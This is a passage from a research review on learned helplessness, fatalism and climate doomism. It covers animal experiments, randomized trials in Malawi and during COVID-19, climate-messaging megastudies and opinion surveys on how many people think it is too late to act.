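The main example is a student who has done badly on the mathematics part of an exam and is about to sit the verbal part. If he blames a lack of intelligence, he will expect to fail the verbal part too, and to fail mathematics again on a retake. If he blames a cold that ruins his arithmetic, he has no reason to expect either failure. If he blames unfair mathematics questions, he may lose hope of passing the retake, but he should approach the verbal part normally and think no worse of himself.

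They also distinguished personal from universal helplessness. A student who thinks he is too stupid to pass believes other people could do what he can't. A father whose child has incurable leukaemia believes nobody can save the child. Both may stop trying, but only the student has reason to think less of himself. In efficacy terms, the student lacks self-efficacy and the father lacks response efficacy.

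A doomer is helpless in the same way as the father, and how he explains his helplessness should affect how far it spreads. Suppose a climate summit fails. A campaigner who blames one government's delegation is blaming something specific that may be gone after the next election. If she instead blames human nature, which is a lasting and very general cause, the theory predicts that she will lose heart about other campaigns too.

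Abramson and colleagues supported the theory mainly by reinterpreting earlier experiments. In one, students who failed a test did worse on a second, apparently unrelated task if they had heard that the first test was a good predictor of college grades than if they thought it was just an experiment in learning. The theory explains this result, but Abramson and colleagues acknowledged that explaining existing evidence gave the theory only limited support, because that evidence had helped to shape it.

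### The reversal of 2016

In 2016 Maier and Seligman concluded that their original theory was backwards. They now think that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged bad events, and that an animal can learn that it has control. They had assumed that an animal tries to escape by default and learns to be passive when its efforts fail.

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence, most of it from rats. In the modern version of the experiment, one rat can stop shocks to its tail by turning a wheel, while a second rat receives the same shocks but has a wheel that does nothing. In both rats, the shocks excite the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of brainstem cells that releases serotonin into many parts of the brain. When these cells are strongly activated, a rat becomes passive and more fearful. In the rat with the working wheel, part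 of the prefrontal cortex detects that turning the wheel stops the shock, then damps the brainstem activity.

Two experiments support this order of events particularly well. In one, researchers switched off the prefrontal cortex in rats that could stop the shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still turned it as efficiently as before, but later behaved like rats that had had no control. In the other, researchers stimulated the same region in rats whose wheel did nothing, and those rats later escaped normally. Protection therefore depended on the prefrontal cortex being active during the shocks, whether or not the rat could control them.

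The new account also explains why helplessness fades. The brainstem cells stay oversensitive for only a few days, and the passivity lasts two or three days. This short duration had always been hard to explain if the animals had learned that their actions were futile. The five dogs that were still helpless after a week had already failed once in the same box, which may have prolonged the effect. Protection lasts much longer. Rats that had control over shocks in adolescence were still protected as adults, 56 days later.

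How much of this applies to people is uncertain, and Baratta and colleagues call their own application to human therapy speculative. Even in rats, the finding is less general than it first appeared, because having control did not protect females, although they learned to turn the wheel as well as males did. The females seemed to learn it as a habit, without using the brain circuit that tracks whether an action produces a result. When a drug made them use that circuit, having control protected them too.

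Some psychologists also think the standard design misses what matters in people. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a comment on the reversal, proposes an experiment in which subjects learn over a long period that they have control, and then learn that they have lost it. This is closer to the experience of a campaigner who used to win and no longer does. The dogs that practised escaping before their inescapable shocks kept trying, which gives some reason to think such a campaigner would persist, though the dogs practised only very briefly.

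### Why a forecast is unlike a shock

Critics of doomism sometimes use the phrase "learned helplessness" to describe how bad news affects its audience. The original theory gave them some support, since readers might quickly learn from a pessimistic article that nothing works. If the revised theory is right, passivity after prolonged adversity doesn't come from learning that nothing works. The obvious remedy would then be to give people experience of control, for instance by involving them in a local campaign they can win, and a more cheerful article would be a poor substitute.

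Both versions of the theory describe people and animals in a very different position from someone reading about a threat. The dogs and the students could feel the shock or hear the tone, and they tried to stop it and failed dozens of times. Somebody who reads that the world will miss its climate targets has usually not had that experience. Abramson and colleagues mention a control group of students who were told to listen to an inescapable noise without trying to do anything about it, and who did not become helpless. This is a problem for the revised theory too, if that theory applies to people, because under it one might expect the noise alone to make them passive. Perhaps the noise was too mild.

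A fatalistic reader may have reasoned her way to her conclusion from what the article told her. Her belief may be mistaken and may last for years, but it is open to argument, unlike the passivity of the dogs in learned helplessness experiments. Learned helplessness better describes people who have suffered the threat or fought it repeatedly without success, such as a farmer in a fifth year of drought or a lobbyist who has watched twenty years of bills fail.

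Messages can change how fatalistic people are. In an American experiment described in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Hayes and Clerk (2021) made some participants more fatalistic with a message arguing that the pandemic was unstoppable and that efforts to slow it might do more harm than good. An optimistic message about the effectiveness of coping efforts and people's connection with one another made participants less fatalistic. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, a later study of opinion in China, reports that Hayes and Clerk also found that the more fatalistic participants were less inclined to support measures against the virus after reading a message.

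The experiment is good evidence that a doomist message can produce fatalism, at least for a few minutes, but weaker evidence that fatalism then reduces support for the measures. The most fatalistic participants may have differed from the others beforehand. The message also argued that the measures might do harm, which could turn a reader against lockdowns without making them a fatalist.

Fear may not produce fatalism. *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal* reports a survey in which people who were more afraid of COVID-19 were also more fatalistic in Switzerland, but not in Israel.

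### Kerwin's trial in Malawi

Hayes and Clerk's message told people outright that the pandemic was unstoppable. The models of rational fatalism predict, more surprisingly, that people can become fatalistic merely by believing that a risk is very high. Two large trials have tested this prediction by randomizing the risk estimates people were given. The randomization makes them better evidence than, for example, surveys on cancer, which can show that fatalistic people neglect their health but not whether the fatalism or the neglect came first.

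Kerwin ran his trial from August to December 2012 in the Zomba district of southern Malawi, where people had talked fatalistically about HIV in earlier interviews. He chose 70 villages at random and assigned half to receive information. His interviewers questioned 1,503 sexually active adults and reached 1,292 of them again one to four months later. At the end of the first interview, people in the information villages learned that someone who has regular unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10% chance of catching HIV in a year.

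In the villages that received no information, people put the risk of catching HIV from an infected partner at 91% on average over a year and 74% for a single sex act. Nearly half of all participants thought that one act with an infected partner was certain to transmit the virus. Kerwin found a likely source of this belief in a school textbook, which mentioned the transmission rate only through a story about a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex. The information lowered both risk estimates by nearly 40 percentage points.

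Information that made sex seem safer increased sexual activity by about 11% on average, but the effect depended on people's earlier beliefs. Kerwin had asked each person beforehand how likely they were to get HIV from a single unprotected act with a randomly chosen attractive local person, taking into account that the partner might not be infected. Among the nine-tenths of people with lower estimates, sexual activity rose by 15% on average. Among the tenth with the highest estimates, it fell by 49%, or about 0.8 acts a week, which contradicts the idea that people always take more risks when an activity seems safer.

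Other results fit Kerwin's explanation. Within the top tenth, people who had been having more sex than the median cut back by 64%, nearly three times as much as the rest, which would be expected if past or unavoidable exposures make people feel doomed. The information also made people in the top tenth about 25 percentage points more likely to report having taken an HIV test since the first interview. A person can learn more from a test if she thinks she may have escaped infection than if she is sure that she is infected or soon will be.

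The response was similar among people who thought they might already have HIV and those who thought they did not. Kerwin infers that fatalism in his sample came mostly from expecting future infections that people felt unable to avoid. That would make this fatalism more like doomism, which is also a belief about the future. But only 43 people in the top tenth thought they might be infected, so the comparison is weak.

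The trial fits the model's general idea better than its mathematics. In the model, fatalism becomes rational at a risk of 39% per act for someone with two unavoidable exposures. The typical person in the study put the risk at about 40%, and most had been sexually active for years, so a majority of the sample should probably have been fatalists. Yet the response reversed only among people whose estimates were above 80%, so people seem to be much slower to give up than the model implies. Kerwin suggests that they may use a cruder rule, assuming they are safe up to some number of exposures and certainly infected beyond it.

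The result also relies on a small group and on self-reports. The top tenth contained 112 people from 57 villages. Kerwin measured sexual activity by asking people to go through the previous seven days, because he couldn't afford medical tests and thought they would show little about fatalism anyway. Self-reports are especially worrying for the finding on HIV tests, because in other research in the same district, people reported more than four times as many tests as official records showed.

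About 14% of participants dropped out between the interviews, including 20% of the men, many of whom had left to look for casual work. Dropout probably doesn't explain the main result, because it was about equal in the villages with and without the information, and the result holds for women alone.

A harder problem is that Kerwin randomised the information but not people's earlier beliefs. The top tenth were older and had been sexually active for longer than everyone else, and something other than their beliefs might explain why they responded differently. He adjusted for many such differences and calculated that unmeasured ones would have to matter two and a half times as much as the measured ones to explain the result away. However, when he split his measure of belief in two, the fatalistic pattern appeared with people's estimates of how many potential partners had HIV but not with their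 estimates of how easily it spreads. This is partly because so many people answered 100% to the question about transmission.

Kerwin registered the trial, as *Testing for Fatalism in Responses to HIV Risk Information* (2020), almost eight years after the fieldwork, so the registry entry can't show that he planned the analysis in advance. He used the same measures of belief and behaviour as in a paper he wrote before the trial, which is some reassurance.

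### The COVID-19 trial and the "fatalism effect"

For *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues ran an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. It took place over four days at the end of March 2020, just after Britain had gone into lockdown. Participants believed on average that one infected person would infect 28 others, while expert estimates ranged from one to six. The researchers told some participants that studies put the number at two and others that studies put it at five. Both statements were true, because the studies disagreed. A control group received no figure.

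Both groups read the same message except for the number, so a difference between them should come from how infectious they thought the virus was. Comparing informed with uninformed people would be less clear, because any message about infection might remind people to wash their hands.

Participants then said how likely they were to take three precautions if the outbreak was still going on in two months. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "extremely likely":

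| Precaution | After reading "two people" | Change after reading "five people" |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid meeting people at high risk | 93.7% | −2.6 points |
| Wash hands frequently | 98.4% | −1.3 points |
| Work from home | 46.6% | −1.9 points (not significant) |

People who read the higher figure were less willing to take precautions, which Akesson and colleagues called the fatalism effect. For the following seven days, willingness to avoid people at high risk fell by 2.3 points, and the other two did not change significantly.

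Participants estimated that a carrier would infect 26 people on average after one message and 21 after the other. Dividing the change in willingness by this difference of about five gives an effect per additional expected infection of about half a percentage point for avoiding people at high risk and a quarter of a point for washing hands.

These effects are small, and willingness was so near 100% that it had more room to fall than to rise. Yet the share of people unwilling to avoid those at high risk rose by two-fifths, from 6.3% to 8.9%, which could matter in an epidemic. Akesson and colleagues estimated that if Americans' average estimate rose by eight infections, the loss of life from reduced handwashing alone would be valued at $3.7 billion. That figure rests on thin evidence, since it depends on what volunteers in an online panel said they would probably do in the first weeks of a new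 disease. Akesson and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only intentions and that a finding this novel needs replication.

It is also unclear whether rational fatalism explains the effect. Akesson and colleagues propose a model like Kerwin's, in which you lose little by seeing your friends if the virus is so infectious that you will catch it while shopping anyway. If the model is right, the higher figure should make people who already think infection nearly inevitable less careful, and people with low estimates more careful. Kerwin notes that this difference did not appear. When Akesson and colleagues divided participants by their original estimates, the effect was in the direction of fatalism in almost every group. The only exception was handwashing among people with the highest estimates, who should be the most fatalistic according to the model.

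This test was weak, because they had asked only half the participants for an original estimate, and none of the results for the separate groups was statistically significant. The lowest group also included everyone who gave a figure below 33, from people who agreed with the experts to people who were far off. Still, general discouragement could also explain the result. The higher figure made people less optimistic about their future, by about one percentage point for each additional infection, so some of them may have become less willing to keep up precautions without calculating whether they would catch the virus anyway.

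### From a personal risk to a collective one

Both trials show that correcting an exaggerated fear can make some people more careful. Exaggerating a danger may well make some people less careful, as Kerwin's model implies, but neither trial tested this, because neither made its participants more alarmed. In Malawi, everyone who received information received good news. In the COVID-19 experiment, even the higher figure lowered people's average estimate, from 29 to 26. The trials are still often taken as warnings against frightening people, and Kerwin himself advises caution about such campaigns.

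Part of that finding should carry over to collective threats. Some people who do nothing about such a threat may be overestimating it, so a campaigner shouldn't assume that they need a stronger warning. The Malawi trial suggests that these people are a minority with extreme beliefs, and that a message can have opposite effects on them and on everyone else. An average across an audience could easily hide this difference.

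This mechanism applies much less well to climate change. A person either catches HIV or COVID-19 or doesn't, and she can considerably lower her own risk. If she comes to think infection is inevitable, she loses a real reason to be careful. But her own effect on the climate is tiny, which gives her almost no personal reason to act, so raising her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 90% removes little of that reason. Her reasons to act come instead from what many people could do together, and neither trial measured beliefs about that.

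The precaution that responded most clearly in the COVID-19 trial, avoiding meetings with vulnerable people, is an intermediate case because people take it largely to protect others. Participants may have reasoned that the virus was so infectious that an elderly neighbour would catch it from somebody else anyway. Akesson and colleagues did not ask participants for their reasons, so this is only a guess. A government might reason in the same way about other countries' emissions.

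Taking precautions is also harder than stating an opinion. Abstaining from sex or staying away from a grandparent is a serious sacrifice, and a person who thinks it useless has good reason to stop. Telling a pollster that one supports a carbon tax or a law on AI takes little effort, and even a convinced fatalist might do it out of principle or habit. The two trials of estimated risk therefore provide little evidence about policy support, which neither of them measured.

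Kerwin could honestly reassure people because researchers had measured the risk of HIV transmission and found it far lower than people believed. Nobody has measured the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A researcher who puts that chance at 50% can't honestly tell an audience that it is 5% to reassure them. But she can tell them how far she thinks strict controls would lower it, which would give them a reason to act without understating the danger.

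## Randomised tests of alarming climate messages

### Fear with and without a remedy

Mann and other critics of doomism worry that frightening people about the climate will make them give up. Health campaign researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1950s using fear appeals, messages that try to frighten people into protecting themselves. Their best-known account of when fear works is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992.

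In Witte's model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect her. If she thinks it is minor or remote, she ignores the warning. If it frightens her, she then judges whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). If she is confident of both, she tries to control the danger by acting. Otherwise, she tries to control her fear by avoiding the subject, playing the threat down or deciding that whoever warned her is manipulating her.

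More fear can therefore have opposite effects on two people. On the riverside street, a more frightening flood warning may prompt a man with sandbags to protect his front door, while a neighbour who has none turns off the radio. She has stopped thinking about the flood or persuaded herself that it won't come. Her inaction looks like resignation, but she hasn't concluded that the flood will come whatever she does. The model better explains how alarm could lead to denial than how it could lead to fatalism.

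In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok pooled experiments that had varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. Only six qualified. When efficacy was high, a stronger threat changed behaviour in the intended direction by 0.31 standard deviations, a fairly small effect, but it had no reliable effect when efficacy was low. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers covering about 27,000 people, and counted attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour. On average, fear appeals moved people in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. Appeals that also told people how to deal with the threat worked better, but those that didn't still had some effect, and the team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

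Both meta-analyses support the idea that efficacy makes fear more useful. Neither shows that fear without efficacy makes people do less than they otherwise would, although six experiments are too few to rule that out. Most of this research concerns personal threats, such as smoking, and low efficacy may be a more common problem for climate campaigners than for doctors.

In an early climate experiment, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) found that dire messages about global warming could backfire. Among people who strongly believed that the world is just, a dire message increased scepticism about climate change if it did not present the problem as solvable, and reduced scepticism if it did. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, warned that the original samples had been too small and that public opinion had since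 shifted. Even if the result is right, it concerns people who stop believing in the threat, as Witte's model would predict, rather than people who accept it and give up.

### A trial in 63 countries

The largest test of an alarming climate message is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024). The team compared 11 interventions, consisting of messages and exercises, on 59,440 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. They arrived at these by merging and screening 36 ideas proposed by researchers around the world. Each was designed to take no more than about five minutes. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

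The alarming intervention used what the team calls a "doom and gloom" style. Participants rated their feelings about climate change, including hope, anxiety and helplessness, before and after reading a text illustrated with pictures of climate change's consequences. According to the text, climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and anyone who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

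The trial tested the effect of alarm. Participants read about possible terrors but were not told, as they would be in a doomist text, that it is too late to prevent them. The trial is therefore evidence about doomism only to the extent that alarmed readers reach that conclusion on their own.

Everyone then rated, on scales from 0 to 100, four statements about climate change, such as that it is a global emergency, and nine policies, such as higher carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share a post about climate change on social media.

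Finally, participants could have real trees planted by doing a dull task. Each page showed 60 numbers, and they had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The team paid for one tree for each page they finished, up to eight, and they could stop whenever they liked. Psychologists use tasks like this because sorting several hundred numbers takes effort, unlike agreeing that the climate matters.

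| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect of the alarming text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Describing nearby disasters and their local effects (+2.3%) | No clear change |
| Policy support | Writing a letter to a child who will read it as an adult (+2.6%) | No clear change overall |
| Willingness to share the post | The alarming text (+12.1%) | +12.1% |
| Trees planted | None did better than the control group | Fewer trees |

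The effect on sharing was by far the largest in the trial. It also counts against the view that alarm leads to resignation, because the post was about a remedy. The post said that giving up meat and dairy at two out of three meals could cut food-related emissions by 60%, and called this an easy way to fight climate change. People who had just read the alarming message were more willing than any other group to share the post, although offering to share takes almost no effort.

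Policy support fell among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate, roughly the lower two-thirds of the scale. The text did not reduce it among firm believers, who made up most of the sample. People who doubt the threat are unlikely to become fatalists about it, and may instead have found the text exaggerated and reacted against it.

The fall in tree planting is the trial's main evidence for the critics of doomism. The paper shows the size of the fall only in a chart, where it is less than one tree out of eight. The average participant planted 5.2 trees. In the control group, which read a passage from Dickens, 53.1% of people finished all eight pages of the task, compared with 50.7% of the whole sample, so the interventions as a group did slightly worse than the control.

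### Despair or lack of time?

Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024), a popular account of the trial by members of the team, treats the fall in planting as proof that gloom can "demoralize the public into inaction". Vlasceanu and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself. They suggest that the text may have made individual efforts such as planting trees seem futile, but they also list other possible explanations, including that participants had run out of patience.

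The pattern across the interventions fits impatience better than despair. Three others also clearly lowered planting, and two of them were not gloomy. In one, participants looked at a flyer inviting them to join their fellow citizens in reducing their carbon footprints, then answered 15 questions about it. In the other, they wrote to a child about what they were doing to keep the planet habitable. Neither seems likely to cause despair. But all four interventions that lowered planting were among the slowest to complete, whereas the control group had to spend only ten seconds on their novel. The planting task always came last, in a study that people expected to take about 15 minutes.

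After adjusting for the time people spent on each intervention, the team found that five of the other interventions increased planting. Some still reduced it, so time may not be the whole explanation. The adjustment is only a rough guide, because people who linger over a text may be more conscientious than people who skim it, or more tired by the end, and holding time constant mixes these differences with the effect of the message.

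In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) dealt with the problem better by giving people a task in which effort took no extra time. The participants came from six of the countries and had already been through one of the 11 interventions or the control passage. In each of 24 rounds, they could rest for ten seconds and earn a small donation for charity, or spend the same ten seconds clicking boxes at between 50% and 95% of their fastest rate, usually for a much larger donation. Half the rounds benefited a charity that cuts carbon emissions and half a charity that feeds people.

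Two interventions consistently increased people's willingness to work for the climate. One presented protecting the environment as patriotic, and the other was the exercise about nearby disasters, which had lowered tree planting in the main trial. In that exercise, Americans read about hurricanes that had killed 232 people, and all participants had to describe how climate change would affect their own family and friends. Yet it made people try harder when extra effort took no extra time. The doom-and-gloom text did not consistently increase willingness, so these results give no reason to think that it motivates people either. The sample was also selective, because Cutler and colleagues excluded nearly half of the 5,866 people who reached the task, mostly for missing too many rounds.

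The emotion ratings test the despair explanation more directly. In *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, Spampatti and Doell analysed the 5,167 people who had read the alarming text. They report that anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt rose after reading, but do not list helplessness among the feelings that rose. Readers with stronger negative emotions also showed more belief, policy support, sharing and tree planting. Indifference, not helplessness, best predicted weaker results. These links are only correlations, because everyone analysed had read the same text, and people who care more about the climate probably both feel worse and plant more trees. Still, if the text had reduced planting by making readers feel helpless, helplessness should have been prominent in these results.

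The planting task may also be a poor measure of commitment to the climate. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024), a further analysis of the control groups in 60 countries, found that people on the left believed in climate change more strongly than people on the right and supported climate policy more, but both groups planted about five trees. Some people presumably sort numbers because they like trees or like to finish what they start. But the task isn't meaningless, since Vlasceanu and colleagues found that people who supported climate policy more strongly planted more trees.

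Even if the text convinced some readers that planting eight trees was futile, they did not necessarily become fatalistic about the climate, and may have wanted a carbon tax even more.

### Alarm in three American trials

Three later trials, all in the United States, also compared many messages at once. Alarming messages did very well in one and moderately well in another.

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, including Mann, 2025) tested 17 interventions on 7,624 adults who already believed in climate change. Participants said how much more or less they intended to do each of 12 actions, from eating vegan meals to volunteering and donating. They also rated how much each action would help if many people did it, a measure of belief in collective action.

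An alarming intervention raised intentions the most. Participants imagined themselves living through a bad future that climate change had caused and people could have prevented. This made them angrier and more afraid, and they thought the risk was greater. Imagining a fictional character in the same future also raised intentions, but by less. Imagining a good future brought about by climate action had no clear effect, whether participants pictured themselves or somebody else in it.

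This result supports frightening people, but not telling them they are doomed. The imagined future was preventable, and imagining it may have reminded people of what they could still do. That fits Mann's long-held view that campaigners should convey urgency and agency together.

The trial fits Witte's model less well. The frightening exercise increased intentions to act without making people think that the actions would achieve more. Facts about how far each action would cut emissions raised people's estimates of the impact but not their intentions. Perhaps these participants, who all accepted climate change and leaned left, already had enough confidence in the actions and lacked only a sense of danger. A more doubtful audience might respond differently. Sinclair and colleagues also measured only intentions, and in the 63-country trial a backfire seemed to appear in the real task but not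 in the stated opinions.

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) studied civic action on climate change in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*. They recruited 31,324 Americans and tested 17 interventions against a control group that watched a video about tying knots. Participants could sign up for newsletters from climate groups, sign a petition, write a letter that the team delivered to their political representative, and decide whether to donate money the team had provided. They also said how far they would commit to actions such as joining a climate march or moving their savings out of banks that finance fossil fuels.

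One of the most effective interventions combined accounts of successful campaigns with a message that taking part would make people happier and bring them closer to others. It raised public advocacy (such as newsletter sign-ups and commitments to march) by 10 percentage points and political advocacy (such as petitions and letters) by 6. In follow-up experiments, neither part did as well alone.

The most openly frightening intervention warned of rising seas, stronger hurricanes and "incredible heat waves", said that children, old people and the poor would suffer most, and offered possible solutions. Goldwert and colleagues report that it was less effective than the intervention combining efficacy and good feelings. This is some evidence for preferring encouragement to fear, but the two texts differed in many other ways, including the appeal to injustice, so fear may not be why the first was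 less effective.

Other worrying messages did better. One corrected people's beliefs about how climate change affects household costs, and asked them to write about how it might disrupt their own lives and how they might get involved. It raised commitments to fly less and eat less beef by 6 points, and also increased advocacy. Another appealed to the purity of America's landscapes and the need to defend them "before it is too late". It raised financial advocacy by 6 points and was the most effective at increasing actual donations. It also worked among Republicans, on whom most of the other messages had little effect. A deadline can be alarming, but it implies there is still time, so "before it is too late" is close to the opposite of a doomist message.

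The trial also helps to explain the reduced tree planting in the 63-country study. The knot-tying video lasted five minutes, about as long as the interventions, so the control group no longer reached the tasks sooner. Here the letter to a child, which had lowered tree planting, increased financial advocacy and commitments to change personal habits. Goldwert and colleagues presented the opportunities to act in random order and found that people did less as the survey went on. This decline would have most affected an optional task at the very end, like the planting task.

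The researchers invited everyone back two weeks later and found no remaining differences between the groups, but only about a quarter returned, too few to show whether the effects had worn off. A single hopeful or frightening message may well have little lasting effect. None of these trials tested the effect of reading alarming news every day for years.

The third trial had the smallest effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested the ten messages that climate researchers cite most often, on 13,544 Americans. The journal accepted the study plan in 2023, before the results were known, which makes it harder to hide disappointing results. Six of the ten messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. None of the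 ten increased donations.

ScienceUpFirst's *a registered report megastudy*, a short summary of the trial, names two of the most successful messages. One stressed that scientists agree about human-caused climate change and warned readers about attempts to fake a debate. The other, like the appeal in Goldwert's trial, was about keeping American land pure. Neither relies mainly on terror, though the second implies something precious is under threat.

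The donation result is a useful standard for judging alarming messages. Vlasceanu and colleagues' text failed to increase behaviour that requires personal sacrifice, but so did the ten best-known messages in Voelkel's trial. Such behaviour is hard to change with a few paragraphs of any kind. A message's failure is therefore evidence of despair only if its readers do less than a control group that spent as much time and attention.

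### Why good news can weaken motivation

In 2016 the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding tested news of progress in cutting carbon emissions as an alternative to frightening messages. People who read an optimistic account of that progress saw climate change as less of a risk, and felt less distressed about it, than people who read a pessimistic account. This made them less motivated to help reduce emissions. Hornsey and Fielding had considered that good news might give people hope and so make them feel more able to help, but they found no sign of this, and the good news seemed to make people complacent instead.

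The result is easier to understand if one separates good news about the threat from good news about action. "Emissions are levelling off" is the first kind, and it may suggest that somebody else is dealing with the problem. Only the second kind, such as "This campaign got a law passed", gives people a reason to join in. On the riverside street, most people would go back to bed if they heard that the river had stopped rising, but they might come out and build a wall if they heard that the next street had held off the water with one.

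This distinction could explain why hopeful messages have had mixed results. Hornsey and Fielding offered good news about the threat. Sinclair and colleagues' good futures showed the benefits of acting, but a pleasant scene decades away may not make anyone feel urgency. Goldwert and colleagues' most successful text described campaigns that ordinary people had already won. In the 63-country trial, an intervention about successful collective action, using the ozone layer's recovery as an example, also increased policy support, though not tree planting.

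The Resilience article concludes from earlier research on persuasion that fear appeals are "only really effective" if they increase people's sense of efficacy and ask for something they need do only once. Tannenbaum's meta-analysis supports a weaker claim, that both conditions made fear appeals more effective but the appeals had some effect without them. Campaigners don't have to remove every frightening fact from a speech, and their time would probably be better spent adding a credible account of what people could do about those facts.

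### Trials aimed at doom itself

None of these trials tested the message that nobody can prevent catastrophe. The closest published experiment is Hayes and Clerk's on COVID-19, in which some participants read that the pandemic was unstoppable. Two more recent projects come closer to testing climate doomism, but neither has published results.

Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) registered a survey experiment, *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, with a planned sample of 10,000 Americans. One group receives the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's projections of the effects of climate change. Another receives these and projections of economic and population growth. Separate control groups receive neither. The researchers then measure emotions, expectations about the future, approval of protests and support for climate policies. These include both mild policies, such as moderate carbon taxes,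 and drastic ones, such as bans on fossil fuels. Participants also choose between keeping a sum of money and using it to cut emissions.

The experiment's most distinctive message is closer to reassurance. It tells participants that the projections are based on a richer future world, which may surprise people who expect civilisation to collapse. Despite the paper's title, no one is told that they are doomed. The three economists predict that adding the growth projections will reduce support for drastic measures. If they are right, some Americans support those measures partly because they expect the worst, which is the opposite of resignation. If support rises instead, that would be evidence that gloom about the future had been discouraging people from supporting such measures.

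The trial may be too small to settle the question. With the planned groups, it can reliably detect a difference of 4.4 percentage points from the projected effects of climate change alone, and 3.6 points when it adds the growth projections. The successful messages in Voelkel's trial shifted attitudes by only 1 to 4 points. The new trial could easily miss an effect of that size, so finding no effect would be weak evidence that there was none. Its registered end date is January 2027.

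The other project, *Wired to fail?*, is an experiment planned for spring 2026 and scheduled for presentation at a conference that August. It examines the effects of a popular claim that people fail to act on climate change because evolution has left them unable to respond to distant and abstract threats. The researchers suspect that this claim is self-fulfilling because it makes paralysis seem natural. One group reads a text that promotes the claim, another reads about successful climate campaigns, and a third reads something unrelated. All three then answer questions about fatalism, collective efficacy, policy support and what they intend to do.

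The message in this experiment is much closer to doomism, because its claim is that people will fail whatever the facts about the climate. It resembles what Lamb and colleagues call surrender, and it attributes the failure to human nature, the kind of lasting and general cause that Abramson and colleagues thought would make helplessness spread. The measures are also well chosen, because they can distinguish between two possible effects. The text might make readers more fatalistic and less willing to support climate policy, as critics of doomism expect, or it might change their beliefs about human nature without changing their support for a carbon tax.

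## Surveys on fatalism, personal action and policy support

Most of the evidence on doomism comes from surveys, because no published trial has tested the message that nobody can prevent climate catastrophe. Researchers compare the habits and opinions of people who already believe this with those of everyone else. Surveys can reach tens of thousands of people, but researchers cannot control who becomes a fatalist or why.

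### How many people think it is too late

In July 2025, the Canadian news outlet iPolitics published an interview in which David Suzuki declared the fight against climate change lost. At the end of August, researchers surveyed 1,431 Canadians to find out how many agreed. Ross reports in *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* that 11 to 12% were climate doomers, meaning they believed that climate action no longer matters, while Canadians guessed that the figure was 42%.

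On a riverside street of forty households, this overestimate is like believing that seventeen have given up on the flood when only four or five have. Someone who believes that may see little point in proposing a flood wall. The overestimate could therefore weaken collective efficacy even among people who are not fatalists, and constant warnings about the spread of doomism might make it worse, though this is conjecture.

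Social media may explain part of the gap. Up to 37% of people who use Bluesky, a small social network, called themselves doomers. That figure probably comes from few respondents, but anyone who follows climate arguments online is likely to meet far more doomers there than offline.

About 18% of Canadians remembered Suzuki's headline, and 54% of those, or roughly one Canadian in ten, discussed it with people they knew. The most common reactions to it were frustration, helplessness and anxiety. Ross calls for research into whether doomism affects climate action, since a single survey taken after the interview can't show whether anyone gave up because of it. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, which published the survey, did not determine whether the headline reflected Suzuki's real outlook.

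Americans gave similar answers when YouGov polled 1,126 of them in December 2025. Only 9% thought it was already too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change. Another 40% thought people could still avoid them by drastically changing course, 17% thought current efforts would be enough, and 9% thought no effort was needed.

In the same poll, however, a quarter of Americans said climate change was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. Even if that quarter included everyone who thought it was too late, about 16% of Americans would still expect extinction without thinking it too late. These people are pessimists but not fatalists, assuming they thought carefully about both questions. Some may not have, since fewer people expected climate change to harm them a great deal in the next fifty years than expected it to cause human extinction.

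Ipsos' *Climate fatalism grips young people worldwide* is one source of the common impression that young people are especially fatalistic. In early 2021, Ipsos and Futerra, a sustainability consultancy, surveyed 19,520 people in 27 countries and found that 20% of those under 35 thought it was too late to fix climate change, while the other 80% did not say so. Ipsos also described the young as 66% more fatalistic about cutting emissions enough, but this is a relative difference, which a gap as small as 12% versus 20% would produce.

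Ipsos said it did not find this fatalism in older groups, but researchers in England later did. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* sorted people aged 50 and over into five groups by their answers to questions about climate risk. It classed 11.1% as aware of the risk but fatalistic, almost twice the 5.8% who dismissed it.

The highest figures come from asking young people whether humanity is doomed. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56% agreed that it was. Researchers at Lakehead University then surveyed 1,000 Canadians of the same age, and 48% agreed, according to blogTO's *Nearly half of young Canadians think humanity is totally doomed* (2023).

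| Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2025 (YouGov) | It is already too late to avoid the worst effects | 9% |
| Canadian adults, 2025 (Ross) | Climate action no longer matters | 11–12% |
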